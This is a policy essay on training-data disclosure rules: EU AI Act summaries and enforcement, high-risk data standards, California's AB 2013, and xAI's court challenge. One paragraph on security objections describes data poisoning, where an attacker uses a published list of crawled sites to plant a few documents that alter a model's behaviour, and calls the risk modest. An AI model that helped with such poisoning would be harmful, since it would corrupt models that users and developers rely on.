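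The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers who had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

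In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, not training data (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's site still described the investigation of the summaries as under way.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a provider used specific content. Someone else would therefore have to show that a summary was false. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a whistleblower tool that an employee could use to do this. The signatories of the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes complain more broadly that the most demanding duties on AI developers rest on the developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build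 the capacity to verify those declarations.

### How much should providers disclose?

Providers mainly argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. Reuters, in *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024), described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and xAI is fighting a similar Californian law on this ground. A competitor could learn something from a list of 200,000 domains, but not how much of each source the developer used or how it filtered the text, because the template leaves out the exact mix and requires only general descriptions of processing. Developers also have a less respectable reason for secrecy, since a detailed list would help copyright holders sue them.

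A provider could also object on security grounds. A small number of documents can change a model's behaviour, and an attacker could use a list of crawled sites to decide where to plant them. This risk is probably modest, because an attacker can already guess that a crawler will visit the largest sites, and a list published after training comes too late to help anyone plant documents in that model's training data.

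Another objection is the work involved, which is why small companies are allowed to list fewer domains. Blankvoort and colleagues reply in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that well-funded laboratories should manage what small teams have already done. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a developer that uses only public or licensed datasets has no crawl to describe. Still, a company that runs a crawler can count how much it took from each site and rank the totals without difficulty.

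Rights holders want to know whether a developer used their work, and a current case shows what happens when they can't find out. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court referred questions about the case to the EU's Court of Justice, including two about training. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges that those two were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. A domain list might have supplied some evidence, but the questions might still have been hypothetical, because Szpunar also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

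Researchers want to know more about how developers processed the data. Open Future warns that a company could answer the question about illegal content with "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms" and technically comply. Someone studying gender bias would not learn from that answer whether the filters had changed how often women appeared in the data.

Even a complete list of sources would not show how developers chose them. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there or how anyone could contest it. For example, a developer decides which pages its crawler visits first and how the crawler finds new ones. Orr cites research showing that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Developers also tend to write documentation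 afterwards, in a way that makes each decision look inevitable.

C4 illustrates Orr's point. A list of its domains would not have shown how much African American English its word filter removed, or why its makers chose those words. But the criticism matters less to an author who wants to know whether a developer used her book, because she needs a more detailed list rather than the developer's reasons. Reasons are even harder to check than sources, so requiring them might produce more vague answers unless developers had to keep records as they worked.

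### Data and tests for high-risk systems

A provider can comply with Article 53(1)(d) even if its training data are poor, provided it describes them accurately. The Act sets standards for the data themselves only for systems it classes as high-risk because of how they are used. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses credit, and safety components for robot-assisted surgery.

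Under Article 10, the data for training, validating and testing such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The standard depends on the system's intended purpose and on where and for whom it will work. Developers must also consider where the data came from, what they assume the data measure, and whether the data contain biases that could harm people. Article 9 requires them to test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and thresholds they set in advance to suit its purpose.

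The developer of a chest X-ray classifier would first have to specify which hospitals and patients the classifier is for, then collect images that represent them. The developer could estimate how many labels are wrong by having a second group of radiologists relabel a random sample. Before testing, the developer might set a requirement that the classifier miss at most 5% of sick men and 5% of sick women at each of five hospitals.

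That makes ten groups. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer needs about 60 sick patients in each group, with no misses, to be 95% confident that the requirement holds there. That is 600 sick patients in total, and finding them takes about 60,000 X-rays if one patient in 100 has the disease. A test that allows one miss per group needs 93 sick patients in each. A developer who reported only average accuracy would need far fewer, but would not learn whether the classifier fails at one of the hospitals.

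Setting the metric in advance stops a developer from running many tests and reporting only the most flattering one, but the metric may still be a bad proxy. The makers of the hospital risk score could have promised to predict cost accurately and done so. Article 10 might have helped more, because it would have required them to state their assumption that spending measures need, and an inspector could have challenged it. What counts as "sufficiently" representative data is also open to argument.

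These duties are harder to meet for a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's language model. If the company sells software that sorts job applications, it may want to know how the model's training data portray women or older workers. The public summary would give only a size range, some languages and general descriptions of the content, so the company would have to rely mostly on testing the product's outputs.

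None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Goodwin, a law firm, notes that the delay gives companies more time while the Commission finishes its technical guidance, but does not affect the rules for general-purpose models. In the meantime, medical software such as an X-ray classifier must still meet the EU's existing rules for medical devices, but software that sorts job applications has no comparable approval process.

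## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge to it

California also requires AI developers to publish descriptions of their training data, but it gives them much more freedom than the EU does over how to write them. The state enacted the law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days before it took effect, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to strike it down. The outcome may depend on whether the descriptions are of any use to the public.

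### What the law requires

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that can produce content such as text or images) and offers it to Californians, even for free. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022. A developer must publish its documentation before each new release, including any update that materially changes how the system performs, which can include fine-tuning. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law makes no general exception for small companies or open-weight models.

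The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the summary has to cover twelve topics:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range
4. The types of data points (for labelled data, the types of label)
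5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers with the identities removed
9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing
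11. The dates when the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

The law defines training to include testing and validation, so developers must also describe their test data. The topics they must cover do not include overlap between the training data and the test data.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft in the national airspace, and military or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It does not specify a format for the summaries, name an enforcer or set its own penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis of the bill, predicted that enforcement would rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty for failing to publish ten summaries would be $25,000 if a court counted each missing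 summary as a violation, but far more if it counted a violation for every Californian who used the systems.

Private parties can also sue under that law, but Shen and colleagues point out that a plaintiff must have lost money because of the missing disclosure. An author would find that harder to prove than a loss from the copying itself, and she couldn't collect penalties.

### From "a description" to "a high-level summary"

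In April 2024 the bill covered all AI systems and required a description of each dataset, including sample values. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company's choice of data helps distinguish it from competitors. The coalition also doubted that disclosure would help anyone judge a model, since a model trained on certain data may still do badly at a particular task.

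The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted part of the first objection. It reasoned in its analysis that even if no single answer was proprietary, the answers together might let competitors infer exactly which data a developer had used. It therefore proposed replacing "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets".

The change from "each dataset" to "the datasets" may matter as much as the change from a description to a summary. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on web pages, licensed novels and patient records bought from a broker. A description of each dataset would reveal that the developer had patient records. A summary of all three might mention only "public, licensed and purchased data, some of which may include personal information". The law's wording could be read to allow a collective summary like this, although the law firm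 ECJ writes in a commentary that it is arguably contrary to the law's purpose and text.

Later amendments allowed developers to give dataset sizes as ranges, added exemptions and limited the law to generative AI. The limit to generative AI excluded some of the systems that had worried supporters most. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers, but a program that only scores job applicants isn't generative. The hospital risk score would also fall outside the law. Without that limit, the score's makers would have had to disclose, under the fourth topic, that they used cost as the label.

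Oakland Privacy, another supporter, had warned that without rules on format, developers might publish documents too technical for the public to use. The statements developers published under the final law are easy to read but contain very little information.

### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs and covers all the company's systems. Anthropic published a longer statement. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes and criticises it topic by topic. Johnston's title refers to software that classified Anthropic's whole statement as written by AI. The table compares the two companies' answers on five topics.

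| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, synthetic data | Public internet, third parties, labelling services, users who opted in, internally generated data |
| Size | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | May include protected material | May include protected material |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Continuing for most sources; for public data, varies by model |
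| First use | 2021 | No date |

Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. Like the others, it wrote that its data "may include" copyrighted material, but it stated outright that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information. OpenAI and Anthropic were less definite about consumer information. According to Popular AI, xAI's statement also names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. In its EU summary for Grok 4.5, xAI (2026) was more specific, naming its web crawler and listing the types of data it had obtained from third parties.

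The law doesn't limit how wide a reported range can be, so the companies' figures for size mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the same amount of data, even though OpenAI's figure appears a thousand times larger, because a trillion tokens is also a thousand billion. Johnston considers "billions" a large underestimate and compares it with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

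Johnston also checked some of Anthropic's answers. Anthropic referred readers to each model's documentation for the period in which it collected public data, but Johnston did not find this period in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. In 2024, Anthropic had hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and Johnston argues that its statement omits this source unless another company did the scanning.

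A buyer can't use these statements to choose between products, because the companies describe nearly the same mix of sources. A hospital couldn't learn from OpenAI's statement whether a chatbot was trained on medical journals, because the statement mentions medical research only as something OpenAI's systems advance.

An author can learn from the disclosures California requires that a developer may have used copyrighted material, but she could have assumed that already. The law doesn't require developers to tell her whether they used her novel. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel told Californian lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

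The disclosure about synthetic data may be the most useful one for safety researchers, because a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its traits if the two share a starting point. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, disclosed in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that its datasets include "synthetic distilled data", which means it trained on another model's outputs. But the law requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data, whereas the EU form requires them to identify the model that produced it.

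Researchers also want to know what data developers removed. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders need transparency to tell whether a developer has done so. OpenAI says it processes its data using "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, which doesn't reveal whether it removed anything dangerous.

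The first statements may also influence later ones. Goodwin (2026) reported that many developers seemed to be waiting for the large companies to publish and would probably follow their approach.

### The constitutional challenge

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, because xAI had not shown this for any of its three claims.

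xAI first argued that the law would take its trade secrets by forcing it to reveal the sources, sizes and types of its datasets and what it used them for. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that the claim is stronger for models released before the law existed, because their developers could reasonably have expected to keep this information confidential.

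Bernal found that xAI had not identified the secrets it would lose and had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land explains that companies must describe a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in their field. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its own was one. In LawAI's example, if xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method.

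Under its second claim, xAI argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. US courts apply one of three main tests to such laws:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling public interest and a rule tightly fitted to it.
- Intermediate scrutiny requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and to be no more extensive than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer*, generally allows the state to require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome.

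xAI wanted strict scrutiny. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it argued that the exemptions discriminate by viewpoint, because they let developers keep the data behind military models secret but not the data behind models for creative writing. It also argued that California wanted to influence what its models say, and quoted a complaint about biased data. Bernal replied that the quotation came from the California Labor Federation and not from any legislator or the law itself.

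Bernal concluded that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they might use. He was inclined to think that the law met the conditions of the most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. Lawfare describes intermediate scrutiny as more searching than the review courts have traditionally given disclosure laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning.

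Even under that test, Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. His example was a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data. But he allowed that later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use, or that the law requires more than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but not yet a likelihood.

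Finally, xAI called the law too vague to follow. It objected that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that it could not know when a summary was complete because of the phrase "including, but not limited to". Bernal answered that a precise list follows the words "high-level summary", and that xAI had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The law refers to both "development" and "training", and he left open whether data used in development includes more than data used in training. He also declined to consider whether a company must describe the data behind systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not shown that it licensed any.

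xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. California maintained that the law requires "important factual information" that helps consumers choose a product, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported, and that it requires only high-level descriptions. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November.

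California's defense depends on the summaries being useful to consumers but too general to expose a trade secret, while xAI's challenge depends on their being worthless to consumers but valuable to competitors. Either position could be right. An engineer at a rival company may learn more from a list of sources than a customer would, but a statement that a model was trained on licensed medical journals could help a hospital without revealing which articles the developer chose or how it filtered them. The statements published so far are so general that they support California's claim about trade secrets but weaken its claim about usefulness.

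The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the law could survive it and still be struck down later. A ruling earlier that month suggests that the Ninth Circuit may judge a disclosure law's requirements separately. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and financial risk. Sokhansanj warns that if xAI won on a broad reading of the First Amendment, the same reasoning could threaten other AI transparency laws and ordinary disclosure rules in finance and health.

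### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like this one have three weaknesses. The required disclosures don't serve the stated aims (the specification gap), nobody ensures they are complete and true (the enforcement gap), and they don't change how developers behave (the impact gap).

The specification gap is clearest for the author, who would still not know whether her novel was used even if every developer complied perfectly. The buyer's problem is partly one of compliance, because the law asks for the "sources or owners" of the datasets and a developer could answer by naming them. Shen and colleagues list some aims that a description can serve, such as checking whether the data came from diverse sources. Stricter enforcement might therefore get buyers more useful answers without changing the law.

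Their main evidence for the enforcement gap comes from American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture abandoned random sampling as a way to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue over a false label, though competitors do.

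These figures are old, and the 48% applies to only two vitamins, so they don't show how often labels are wrong today. The comparison with AI may also make the disclosure laws look more effective than they are. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a tin of food, but outsiders have no comparable way to measure how much of a chatbot's training data was under copyright, and membership tests are too unreliable to provide one. Also, the FDA could find errors only because the labels contained definite claims. An inspector with complete access to OpenAI's data could hardly prove that the company was wrong to write that the data "may be protected by copyright".

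Food labels also show the problem with vague disclosures. After a new American law made companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a lower risk of being penalized for declaring too much than for declaring too little. Similarly, the statement "may include personal information" protects a developer whatever the data contain, but doesn't help a customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data.

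Shen and colleagues also expect some developers to decide that violating AB 2013 is less risky than disclosing their training data, because a copyright claim could cost far more than a penalty under the law.

Shen and colleagues' argument about impact is more speculative, because they made it in the month the law took effect. They doubt that customers will understand the disclosures or have another model to switch to, and both are needed for disclosure to change developers' behaviour. American home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and don't stop predatory lending. If every good model was trained on most of the web, a customer who dislikes that has no alternative.

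Tech Policy Press replies that food, drug and car companies also fought disclosure laws that made products safer. That history is encouraging, but governments often tightened safety standards as well, which could explain much of the improvement.

Customers don't have to read the statements to benefit from them, because courts, journalists and regulators can use even a poor one as a starting point. Johnston did this by comparing Anthropic's answers with its model documentation and with what was publicly known about its book scanning. Shen and colleagues agree that disclosure should aim to help these intermediaries. A false statement can also create liability under the Unfair Competition Law. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

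This reply works only if developers make claims that someone could show to be false. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had disclosed just nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. A federal judge called the likelihood that it had used only nine "rather fanciful". The judge had a specific number to doubt, which a statement that Meta's data "may include magazines" would not have provided. But Meta made the disclosure in a lawsuit, where a court can demand further answers, and a reader of a company's website can't.

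Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format, a central website and one agency with the money to enforce the rules. More specific public statements would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. Sokhansanj points to a compromise in other AI laws, which let developers redact trade secrets from public documents or send sensitive information to a regulator instead. A regulator with the full account could check whether the public summary was true, but an author who wanted to know whether her book was used would have to rely on the regulator to look for it.
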